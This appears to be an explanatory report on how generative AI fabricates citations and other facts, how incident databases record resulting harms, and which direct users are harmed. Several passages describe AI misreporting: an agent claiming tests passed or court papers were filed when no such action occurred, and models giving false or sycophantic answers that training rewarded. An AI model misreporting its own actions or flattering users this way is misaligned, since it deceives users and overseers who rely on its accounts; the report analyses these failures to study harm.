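# Harms to Direct Users of Generative AI from Fabricated Output

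## How generative models write, and how their failures are reported

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video on request. Sometimes the text contains a fabrication, which is a specific item, such as a court case or a quotation, that the system made up and presents as fact. People and organisations that use these systems can be harmed if they believe it. The problem starts with how the systems write. Much of what the public knows about the harm comes from a few databases of reported failures.

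In a hypothetical example, a tenant without a lawyer faces eviction for withholding rent after the landlord left the heating broken all winter. The tenant asks a chatbot for a precedent, meaning an earlier court decision that supports the tenant's argument. The chatbot returns *Brandt v. Kessel Properties*, a case that does not exist, with a year, a court, a quotation from the judge and facts that closely match the tenant's own. The tenant copies it into a written answer to the landlord's claim and files the answer with the court.

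### Writing one token at a time

The text came from a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. By the rule of thumb that Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, give, 1,000 English words come to about 1,300 tokens. Software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Some hundreds of these steps make an answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

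$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and each factor also depends on the user's question.

The model does not look up cases at any point in this procedure. Suppose the text so far ends in "Javins v." *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970) is a landmark American decision on landlords' duty to keep housing habitable, and its name appears so often in training text that a model will put nearly all its probability on "First". Now suppose the answer needs a case on the tenant's exact facts, and no famous decision fits. The probability spreads over hundreds of plausible surnames. Say "Brandt" has one chance in 200, and "Kessel" has one in 100 after "Brandt v." The model then has one chance in 20,000 of writing "Brandt v. Kessel". But it will almost certainly write some name, because nearly every likely continuation at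 that point in the sentence is a name.

A generative model produces made-up names and real ones by the same process. Sharpton and colleagues stress that an invented citation reads as fluently and confidently as an accurate one. They also think invention is more common on obscure topics, though they describe the evidence as still developing.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a low temperature, it almost always picks the most likely tokens, so its answers to a repeated question are similar. This consistency doesn't make the answers accurate. If the most likely name is wrong, the tenant will keep getting the same wrong name.

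The probabilities themselves come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjusts it to predict each next token better. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes to a lecture at MIT, write the quantity that pretraining drives down as the average, over the training text, of

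$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The training loss grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the token that came next in the training text. The loss formula has no separate term for truth, so accuracy depends on whether the text is accurate and whether the model learns the fact from it. The text also ends at some date, the knowledge cutoff, so a court decision issued later does not affect the probabilities.

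Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Later training turns it into an assistant, though it still writes by drawing tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank sample answers, and their judgments become a reward signal that shifts the model towards answers people prefer. This can fail the tenant, because a rater who does not look up *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* may well prefer the answer that contains it. Sharpton and colleagues also blame this training for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that some researchers argue human feedback may hide bad behaviour without removing it. Other reinforcement learning replaces the human rater with an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

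### The product around the model

Most people use a generative model through a product built by a deployer, an organisation that offers an AI system to others. The deployer might be an airline with a customer chatbot, or a housing charity with an advice page. It typically gets the model from a developer, though a developer that sells its own chatbot to the public fills both roles. The deployer then typically adds standing instructions, its own documents, filters, and a screen with a warning near the bottom. Two products built on the same model can therefore handle the tenant's question quite differently, and a failure may come from the model, from something the deployer added, or from something the deployer left out.

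Retrieval is probably the most important addition here. Software searches a document collection or the web and pastes the passages it finds into the model's input before the model writes. In the formula above, those passages become part of the text that every later probability depends on, so the model becomes much more likely to write the case names they contain. Sharpton and colleagues treat such tools as a normal part of the assistants researchers use, and think the tools shift the work of checking without ending it. A search might find the tenant a real decision about broken heating that the landlord won, and the answer might still present it as a win for the tenant. Popchanovska and colleagues add that retrieval helps only as far as the documents are good, complete and up to date.

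An agent is a system in which the model takes actions over several steps, such as running code, searching the web or changing files, without a person approving each one. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. The model can then fabricate claims about its own actions as well as about other facts. For example, it can tell the tenant that the papers are now with the court whether or not any software sent them, because it generates that sentence as tokens, like any other. Errors also accumulate, because each step builds on the text of the steps before it.

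### Benchmarks and abstention

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. SimpleQA, which Kalai used in the MIT lecture, consists of short factual questions, each with a single right answer.

The scoring rule has to handle abstention, which means declining to answer, admitting not knowing, or asking for missing information. The lecture gave an example where abstention would have been welcome. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 offered several candidates, including a power company with different initials and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that does not exist.

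Plain accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues describe another rule, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used in 2026. This net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. On a set of 100 questions, Model A might answer all of them and get 60 right, while Model B answers 70, gets 55 right and abstains on 30. A leads on accuracy by 60 to 55, but B leads on the net score by 40 to 20. Kalai's theory of why models guess, discussed later, depends heavily on this difference between the rules.

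A benchmark can show how often a model answers researchers' chosen questions incorrectly. But people don't use those answers in real settings, such as court filings, so evidence that a model's errors harmed anyone must come from other sources.

### Incident databases

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) names three that researchers commonly cite: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They differ in what they count and in whether people or software do the counting.

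The AI Incident Database, which belongs to a non-profit-style community effort called the Responsible AI Collaborative, distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with one or more reports attached. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites a count from March 2026 of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident.

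A case enters the AI Incident Database when someone submits a report and an editor accepts that it documents a qualifying event. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) have editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, they suggest a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

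The guide happens to settle the tenant's case almost exactly. An invented citation in a private draft is normally only a product error. It becomes an incident once it enters "a consequential legal workflow", and filing it with a court is the guide's first example. If a local newspaper wrote the story up, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the invented tenant |
|---|---|
| Title | Tenant's Eviction Filing Reportedly Cited Nonexistent Court Decision Generated by Chatbot |
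| Date | The day of the filing |
| Description | About 500 characters on what happened, the part AI played and the harm |
| Developer | Blank, unless a source identifies the maker of the chatbot |
| Deployer | Chatbot users |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | Courts; parties to legal proceedings |
| Implicated systems | Chatbots; large language models |

The word "reportedly" is there because the database records public allegations without determining whether they are true. The guide counts anyone who intentionally used the system in the event as a deployer, so the tenant is listed as a deployer and, as a party to the case, also as harmed. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) instead follow the European Union's AI Act, under which a private user is not a deployer, and reassign the roles using the original records. This difference matters when counting harmed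 users directly from the database's labels.

The editors add new entries in batches. From May to July 2026 they added 148, which took the numbering to 1,618. Atherton (2026) explains that some of these came from working through older reporting, so a large batch does not necessarily mean that more users were harmed in those months.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is independent of government and industry. According to the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an incident is a sudden event that becomes public as a crisis, loss or breakdown and that causes or could cause harm. AIAAIC also covers controversies, which need not involve harm, such as a backlash against a system whose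 owner was secretive about it.

AIAAIC also relies on people to submit and review cases. Its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires a description, a time and place, the impact, the organisations behind the system, and links to trusted coverage or research. The tenant could not meet that last requirement if nobody had written about the case. Accepted entries contain fairly little information. Their fields include an identifying number, a description, the year, the country, the sector and the operator, according to *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of such databases.

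The OECD's monitor uses language models to record AI incidents and hazards, including those involving language models. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into events. The monitor takes the events that carry AI-related tags. GPT-4o mini discards those that look unrelated to any harm, and GPT-4o, a larger model, sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among the articles overrides the event's first label. Another model writes the title, summary and details of the harm from three of the articles. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles.

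An event counts as an incident there only if it involves injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. For the tenant, losing the home might count as harm to property or a violation of rights, but a wasted hearing and an angry judge don't fit any category very well.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a judge penalised the tenant three months after the filing, news of the penalty could easily produce a second entry, whereas the AI Incident Database would attach it to the first. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that this splitting probably has a real effect on the monitor's totals. At the time of the paper, in April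 2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

The choice of database therefore affects any study that uses it. Allmendinger and colleagues combined all three, screened the monitor's records for actual harm and merged the duplicates they found, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the monitor alone and 2,872 from the other two together. Li and colleagues left the monitor out because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. They filtered the other two by hand for cases where a generative system was at fault. Two of the researchers then coded each of the 499 resulting incidents for who suffered harm, what the harm was and which failure led to it.

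## What counts as fabricated output

An item is a fabrication only if it is specific, the model made it up, the answer presents it as fact, and no such item exists. *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* meets all four conditions. It is specific enough for a court clerk to look up, and the search would find nothing. Neither the tenant's question nor any text the model learned from contained it, so the model made it up. The chatbot presented it as a real precedent.

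The definition applies to one claim at a time. A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check as true or false by itself, and an answer may contain dozens of them. A single sentence can contain a real case, a correct date and an invented quotation.

Most researchers write about hallucination rather than fabrication. The word usually means false output stated as fact, which covers more than fabrication. Heydari and Alavi (2026) report no consensus on its definition in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources. Some researchers mean only invented content, while others also include faulty reasoning, out-of-date statements and bad citations. Heydari and Alavi think this makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucination is.

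### Four definitions in use

The coders who sorted 499 incidents for Li and colleagues marked a case as hallucination when a system made "false, misleading, or inaccurate claims as if they were facts". "Misleading" is the broadest of these terms. If the chatbot cites a genuine eviction case that has nothing to do with heating, the citation may be accurate in every detail and still mislead the tenant. The codebook has separate entries for failures of commonsense reasoning, for gibberish and similar output, and for poor training data. The coders applied every entry that fitted, so one false answer could count under two. For example, they marked false material in court as hallucination and also as improper use, because the person who filed it had not checked it.

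In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. They asked three chatbots about "PGGB" and got three wrong answers, including DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy". An accurate but irrelevant citation would fall outside this definition because it contains no falsehood.

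For their proofs, Kalai and colleagues avoid borderline cases altogether. They take a set $\mathcal{X}$ of plausible texts and divide it into errors and valid texts:

$$\mathcal{X}=\mathcal{E}\cup\mathcal{V},\qquad \mathcal{E}\cap\mathcal{V}=\varnothing$$

For hallucination, the error set $\mathcal{E}$ contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, and abstentions belong to the valid set $\mathcal{V}$. The theory is very general because $\mathcal{E}$ could contain misspellings instead. But it counts a long answer with one wrong date as one error, the same as a long answer that is invented throughout.

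*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) gives a much narrower definition. It uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

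The narrow definition excludes three kinds of false answer: consistent errors learned from bad training data, false statements that a model makes because training rewarded them, and systematic failures of reasoning. It leaves them out because they have different causes, which a single label would hide. Any test that works by repeating the question is limited in the same way. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

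Whether an invented item counts as a confabulation can depend on the model's temperature setting. At an ordinary temperature, a second attempt would probably replace "Brandt" with another surname, but at a very low one the same name would keep coming back. The case would still be fictitious, but the tenant would learn nothing by repeating the question without rewording it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" far more broadly. In the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the term means that a system generates and confidently presents "erroneous or false content". It also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same context, as well as false accounts of how the model reached its answer. A consistent error is therefore a confabulation under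 NIST's definition but not under the one in the 2024 *Nature* paper. "Fabrication" also varies in meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) treats it as another name for the narrow kind of confabulation when the questions are short and factual.

### Errors that resemble fabrication

Some false answers contain nothing invented. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the user's prompt, as opposed to an extrinsic one, which contradicts the training data or the outside world. The model miscounted real letters, so its answer is an ordinary error rather than a fabrication.

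Outdated information is different again, because it was once true. If the legislature shortened the tenant's deadline after the model's knowledge cutoff, the chatbot might give the old one. That error could lose the tenant the case, and Heydari and Alavi would count it as hallucination, but a real statute once set that deadline.

A summary can be unfaithful to its document without fabricating anything. Suppose the tenant asks for a summary of the landlord's letters. If the summary leaves out an offer to repair the boiler, it is unfaithful but adds nothing. If it describes a phone call that never took place, that is fabrication. If it mentions a real call that isn't in the letters, NIST's definition probably covers the statement, because it departs from the input even though it is true.

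A sycophantic chatbot endorses falsehoods that come from the user. If a tenant is sure that any broken heater cancels the whole rent, the chatbot may agree, but it didn't make up that belief. Chatbots often add fabrications of their own, however. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka invented a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT explained it and supplied citations plausible enough that Kubacka checked whether the phenomenon might be real. Any citation to a paper that doesn't exist was ChatGPT's fabrication, even though the phenomenon was Kubacka's invention.

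### Lies, indifference and the choice of word

To lie is to say something you believe is false in order to mislead. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI hallucinations lack this intent and so are not disinformation, which is the deliberate spreading of falsehoods. Shao still counts them as misinformation, defined as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. The argument about intent is harder to maintain for a model that gives false reports because training rewarded them. The *Nature* paper of 2024 says such a model "lies", but keeps the word in quotation marks. Output can be called fabricated without settling whether the model intended to mislead, because the label depends only on what the output presents as fact, where the content came from and whether it exists.

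In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a third option, that the output of language models is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. Hicks and colleagues use "soft bullshit" for speech that shows no concern for truth, and "hard bullshit" for speech that is also intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it generates text that looks right, and any true statements in it are true by accident.

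This argument fits a base model, whose pretraining loss has no separate term for truth, better than it fits a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite findings that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answer is accurate. Anthropic's researchers reported the same year that Claude appears to have circuits that make it decline questions by default, and that these switch off when it has enough information about the subject. Claude can invent an answer when a familiar name switches them off even though it has little information about the person. If so, Claude's output depends, imperfectly, on something related to truth.

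The bullshit label also doesn't distinguish good output from bad. The genuine *Javins* citation and the invented *Brandt* come from the same process, so by this argument both are bullshit. Hicks and colleagues accept that consequence. But a court would penalise only the invented citation, and researchers studying harm need a separate word for it.

The term "hallucination" has also drawn complaints. In computer vision in the 2000s, it was a neutral term for improving an image by adding plausible detail. Researchers later applied it to faulty machine translation, and after ChatGPT's release in 2022 newspapers began using it for chatbots' false statements. The computer scientist Mary Shaw calls this usage "appalling" because it treats the software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Other critics think it helps companies avoid responsibility. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating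 in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), a post on a university website, argues for another medical term, "confabulation". A hallucination is a false sensory experience, while confabulation means forming false memories without intending to deceive or knowing that they are false.

That is arguably a closer match, though it still describes a mind with memories. NIST notes that some commenters objected to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" for attributing human traits to software. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", the word NIST chose. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed "undesirable output", which avoids the problem but also covers output that isn't fabricated, such as a rude reply.

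### Hard cases

If the chatbot cites the real *Javins* decision but adds a quotation that the judge never wrote, the quotation is fabricated output. A tenant who looked up the case name would find the decision and might not check the quotation.

Misdescription of a real source is harder to classify. If an answer says the tenant won a heating case that the landlord actually won, it seems better to call the error misrepresentation, because the case had a real outcome that a reader could check in the judgment. "Fabrication" is then kept for details that correspond to nothing, such as a second hearing that never took place. The distinction is fine, since the tenant's victory could also be called invented, and two careful coders could disagree about it. Such disagreements affect any count of fabricated and misrepresented authorities in court filings.

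An agent that reports a passed test when it never ran one has fabricated an event. The record of what the software executed shows that the test never ran. The narrow definition of confabulation could easily exclude this case, because the agent might write "all tests passed" on every attempt. NIST's definition could apply on two grounds, since the report is false and may also contradict the record of actions earlier in the same context. A user who believes the report may release broken software.

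Fiction is easy to classify when the request is clear. A novelist who asks for a courtroom scene wants invented precedents, and the output doesn't present them as fact. NIST similarly notes that users often want non-factual images, audio and video. Ambiguous requests are harder to classify. If the tenant asks for a sample letter to the landlord, the chatbot may include a realistic case name to show where a citation goes. Unless the chatbot labels the name as a placeholder, the tenant will reasonably take it for a real case.

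As a test, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania in 2024. Blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and darkened the skin around them. The team described the condition in a blog post in March, then in two fake papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. They made the fraud easy to spot. The suffix "-mania" is used for psychiatric conditions, the lead author's university doesn't exist, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS *Enterprise*.

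Chatbots presented bixonimania as a real condition anyway. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. By 2026, chatbots were suggesting it to people who only described the symptoms. Human researchers were also misled, and cited one of the preprints in a paper in the medical journal *Cureus*, which retracted the paper in March 2026. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, several of the systems began to give correct answers.

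Bixonimania is a disease that people invented and described in two fake preprints. A chatbot that repeats the preprints is passing on a bad source. Google's AI Overview did much the same when it presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though Shao classes that example as hallucination. The chatbot's answer becomes a fabrication only where it adds something found in neither preprint, such as a figure for how many people have the disease. The two errors may be equally harmful to the patient, but they need different remedies. Giving the model access to documents can help with a fact it would otherwise invent, but makes matters worse if the search returns the fake preprints. Heydari and Alavi describe a urology system with retrieval that correctly refused to answer a question about "Aadhises", another invented disease, but in that case there were no planted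 papers for the system to find.

A lucky guess is true but has no source behind it. A model that guesses blindly at a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. It produces the right date in the same way as the wrong ones, but the right date isn't a fabrication because it is real. In a medical example from the 2024 *Nature* paper, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The paper describes this alternation as confabulating, although some of the answers are right.

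*Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, uses a formal definition that reverses both verdicts. Its framework has no notion of truth beyond the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A correct birthday that Wikipedia lacks would then be a hallucination, while bixonimania would count as fact once someone described it as a real disease in a Wikipedia article. Kalai and colleagues avoid the second problem in their proofs by assuming that the training data contain no errors. The Gothenburg team showed how easily someone can violate that assumption in practice.

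| Case | Li and colleagues: hallucination | Kalai and colleagues (2026): hallucination | Narrow confabulation | NIST: confabulation | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court case that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | If it changes on repetition | Yes | Yes |
| Real judgment, invented quotation | Yes | Yes | If it changes on repetition | Yes | Yes, the quotation |
| Real judgment, wrong outcome | Yes | Yes | If it changes on repetition | Yes | No |
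| Real citation, accurate but irrelevant | If misleading | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Rule that has since changed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Miscounted letters | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Summary with a true fact missing from the document | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement with a user's false belief | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Only invented support |
| Bixonimania | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Only added details |
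| Agent's report of a test it never ran | Yes | Yes | If it changes on repetition | Yes | Yes |
| Invented case in requested fiction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lucky guess | No | No | Only the pattern of answers | No | No |

From here on, "fabrication" has the meaning in the last column. "Hallucination" appears only where a source uses it, and a count of hallucinations will usually include stale facts and misread documents as well as inventions. "Confabulation" means the narrow, arbitrary kind. This definition of fabrication leaves out some serious errors, since the tenant can lose the home over a misdescribed judgment just as over an invented one.

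## Which direct users are harmed

A direct user is a person or organisation that knowingly interacts with a generative AI system. A third party is someone affected by the output who has not knowingly interacted with the system. In the eviction example, the tenant is a direct user of the chatbot, while the landlord, who must pay a lawyer to search for *Brandt v. Kessel Properties*, is a third party. Harm means any outcome that damages people or their interests, including injury and the loss of money or reputation.

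Li and colleagues call direct users "interacting stakeholders" and require the interaction to be both direct and intentional. They distinguish three kinds of direct user and four kinds of third party:

| Group | Kind | Who belongs to it | Example near the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct user | Individual end user | A person using the system in their own interests | The tenant |
| Direct user | Organisation as end user | An organisation, or someone acting on its behalf | A housing charity whose caseworker drafts defences with a chatbot |
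| Direct user | Developer or deployer | Those who build a model or adapt it for others | The company that offers the chatbot |
| Third party | Individual beyond the end user | A person with a passive part in the incident | The landlord |
| Third party | Organisation beyond the end user | An organisation with a passive part | The court |
| Third party | Community | People who share an interest, a culture or a small area | Other tenants in the town, if judges start to distrust their filings |
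| Third party | Society | A large or scattered mass of people and institutions | The public, if it loses trust in court records |

The wording counts a chatbot's maker as one of its users, which few people would do. This affects the results, because a company that suffers bad publicity over its own chatbot counts as a harmed direct user. The wording also groups employees with their employers. If the charity's caseworker files an invented case and loses the job over it, the caseworker is grouped with the charity because they were acting for it.

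### How the coders worked

The study's first two authors, Megan Li and Wendy Bickersteth, coded the 499 incidents. They practised together on a random tenth, coded the rest independently, and met from time to time to settle every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and any number of failure modes, which are ways in which a system, its makers or its users bring about harm.

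Many reports didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, and in those cases the coders assumed the worst. When one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, for example, the coders treated the decision as wrong and the user as seriously harmed. This rule probably raises the count of harmed individual users, since newspapers rarely report the results of private advice.

Another rule makes harms to direct users less likely to be counted. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the harmed party. If a false answer misled one reader and then spread widely, they could therefore record a harm to society and leave out the reader. It's hard to say which rule had the larger effect.

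### Most reported victims never used the system

Most of the incidents harmed third parties. The largest category was harm to autonomy, with 178 cases, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. All but one of these cases harmed people or organisations other than the end user. Society bore the harm in 105 of the 106 cases of political and economic harm.

Reputational harm was the only category that tended to fall on direct users. Of its 80 cases, 58 were a loss of confidence or trust and 22 were defamation. Defamation usually hurts the person the false statement is about, so most of the harm to direct users is presumably among the other 58. Some of those may be cases of embarrassment to companies whose products failed in public, which is different from a user losing a court case or a job.

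Deliberate abuse contributes a lot to the overall result. The coders found malicious use in 198 incidents, or 40% of the total, and many of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people. When someone makes a deepfake to defraud a company, that person is the direct user and the company is the victim. These cases provide very little evidence about what happens to people who ask a chatbot a question and believe the answer.

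Hallucination was the most common failure in incidents that harmed direct users. The coders recorded it in 56 incidents, about 11% of the total. It was common in text-generating systems, which accounted for 219 incidents, whereas malicious use was the leading failure for every other type of output.

Li and colleagues show the split between kinds of user in bar charts without printed counts, so they don't state how many of the 56 incidents harmed individuals, organisations or deployers. The total is best read as an upper limit on the incidents that harmed direct users, since some hallucinations harm only third parties. If the tenant's chatbot invented a fraud conviction for the landlord and the tenant repeated it online, the landlord might be the only person harmed. Some of the 56 incidents may also not involve fabrication, because the study defines hallucination broadly.

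### The lawyer and the client

*Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth's slides about the study, shows the full coding of one fabrication case. Zachariah Crabill, an attorney in Colorado Springs, filed a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The court denied the motion, and Crabill faced legal repercussions.

As in other court cases, the coders marked both hallucination and improper use. They marked two harms, one to reputation and one to human rights and civil liberties, and two harmed parties, Crabill as the end user and Crabill's client as an individual beyond the end user. The slides list harms and parties separately, but presumably the harm to reputation fell on Crabill and the harm to rights fell on the client, who had a motion denied because of Crabill's conversation with ChatGPT.

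If the client had appeared without a lawyer, as the tenant did, the client would have been the direct user and suffered both harms. In other cases, the client is the direct user and the lawyer is the third party. Michael Cohen, once a lawyer for Donald Trump, admitted accidentally using Google Bard to find fake cases, which his own lawyer then included in a filing in Cohen's case. A count of harmed direct users in court cases therefore depends partly on whether the lawyer or the client used the AI.

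The coding allows only two parties, so it also leaves out whoever at the court had to deal with Crabill's citations and any opposing side, which would have had to answer the motion.

### Where direct use ends

If a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug interaction, receives an invented study and prescribes based on it, the doctor is the direct user, whether acting alone or for a hospital. The patient is a third party, even if the doctor mentioned the chatbot, because the patient never interacted with it. If the patient instead questioned a chatbot provided by the hospital, the patient would be a direct user.

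The study's coding does not always follow this distinction. In 2023 a mental health non-profit called Koko used GPT-3 to help write replies to people seeking support. Critics objected that Koko had not obtained informed consent from the 4,000 people involved. Koko answered that participants had opted in and that an intermediary had looked at each reply before passing it on. Much as in the doctor's case, a human stood between the model and the person in need. Li and Bickersteth nevertheless list the harmed party as an end user, and list undisclosed or unwelcome use among the failures. People who didn't know GPT-3 was being used could hardly have interacted with it intentionally, so by the definition used here they were third parties.

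Someone who reads an AI summary above search results is harder to classify. The reader typed the question and the system answered it, so the interaction is direct. But the reader asked for search results and may not have wanted a generated answer. If the summary has a visible label, it seems reasonable to call someone who reads and uses it a direct user. Someone who misses the label and thinks the text is an extract from a website doesn't knowingly interact with a generative system, and is strictly speaking a third party. A false answer could hurt both readers equally, so any count that separates them will depend on guesses about what they noticed.

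A customer who uses a company's chatbot is easier to classify. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds, knowing that it is a chatbot, is an individual end user, and the airline is the deployer. If the chatbot invents a refund rule, the passenger may lose the fare, or the airline may have to honour a rule it never made. Either way, the one harmed is a direct user. The passenger would be a third party if a human agent had copied the invented rule from a chatbot into an email to the passenger.

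### An earlier study with the opposite result

In 2024 Julia De Miguel Velázquez and three colleagues published *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, an analysis of 639 incident reports covering all kinds of AI. They used language models to classify each harm, its origin and who suffered it. Li and colleagues report that the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person interacting with the system, and that most of the harms were not malicious. Both studies found that autonomy harms were the most common.

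Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the technology, arguing that traditional and generative AI systems cause harm in different ways. They cite a 2024 study of speech generators by Wiebke Hutiri, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Alice Xiang, which found that most harms fell on people other than the person using the generator. Figures in TIME fit this explanation. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incident reports. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to the other three combined.

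The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in method as well as technology. One team used language models to classify the reports, while the other read them and applied its own rules about severity and worst cases. The teams may also have defined "interacting" differently. For instance, it is unclear whether a person misidentified by a police camera has interacted with the facial recognition system. Settling the matter would require coding both sets of incidents with the same codebook.

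A mixture of causes would also explain why direct users look fairly safe in one study and badly exposed in the other. Deepfakes add many third-party victims to the total for generative AI, which lowers direct users' share of that total without making a fabricated answer any less dangerous to the person who asked for it.

### Newer counts

Several larger analyses appeared in 2026, but they divide the victims differently. Allmendinger and colleagues code whether the harm fell on an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. In another, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The student was a direct user and the outlets were third parties, but they record only that the student was an individual and the outlets were organisations.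 Under their scheme, the tenant and the landlord would both be coded as individuals.

In a newer paper, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) studied harm at work. They used GPT-5 to pick out workplace incidents from all 1,256 in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025, and it identified 286 (23%). They then compared the traits of the systems involved with the traits that 202 workers said they wanted for the same tasks. For example, a worker might want a "practical" system for drafting a legal document and get an "imaginative" one. For each mismatch, they used a model to judge whether the incident would still have happened without the mismatch.

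Incidents with imaginative systems have risen over the years, which the researchers attribute to the spread of generative AI. These incidents stand out in the legal sector, which is consistent with professionals receiving fabricated output when they need precision. But "imaginative" is only a rough proxy for fabrication. The 286 incidents are also not a count of harmed workers, because the victim of a workplace incident can be someone else, such as a job applicant when a recruiter uses a biased screening tool.

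The coding rules vary as well. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents that affected children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Its researchers assigned each incident a single primary failure mode. Under that rule, Crabill's case would count as either hallucination or improper use, not both, so one of the two totals would be smaller. In 112 incidents, the reports had too little detail to support one of the harm codes, and the researchers left that code blank, where Li and Bickersteth would have assumed the worst case.

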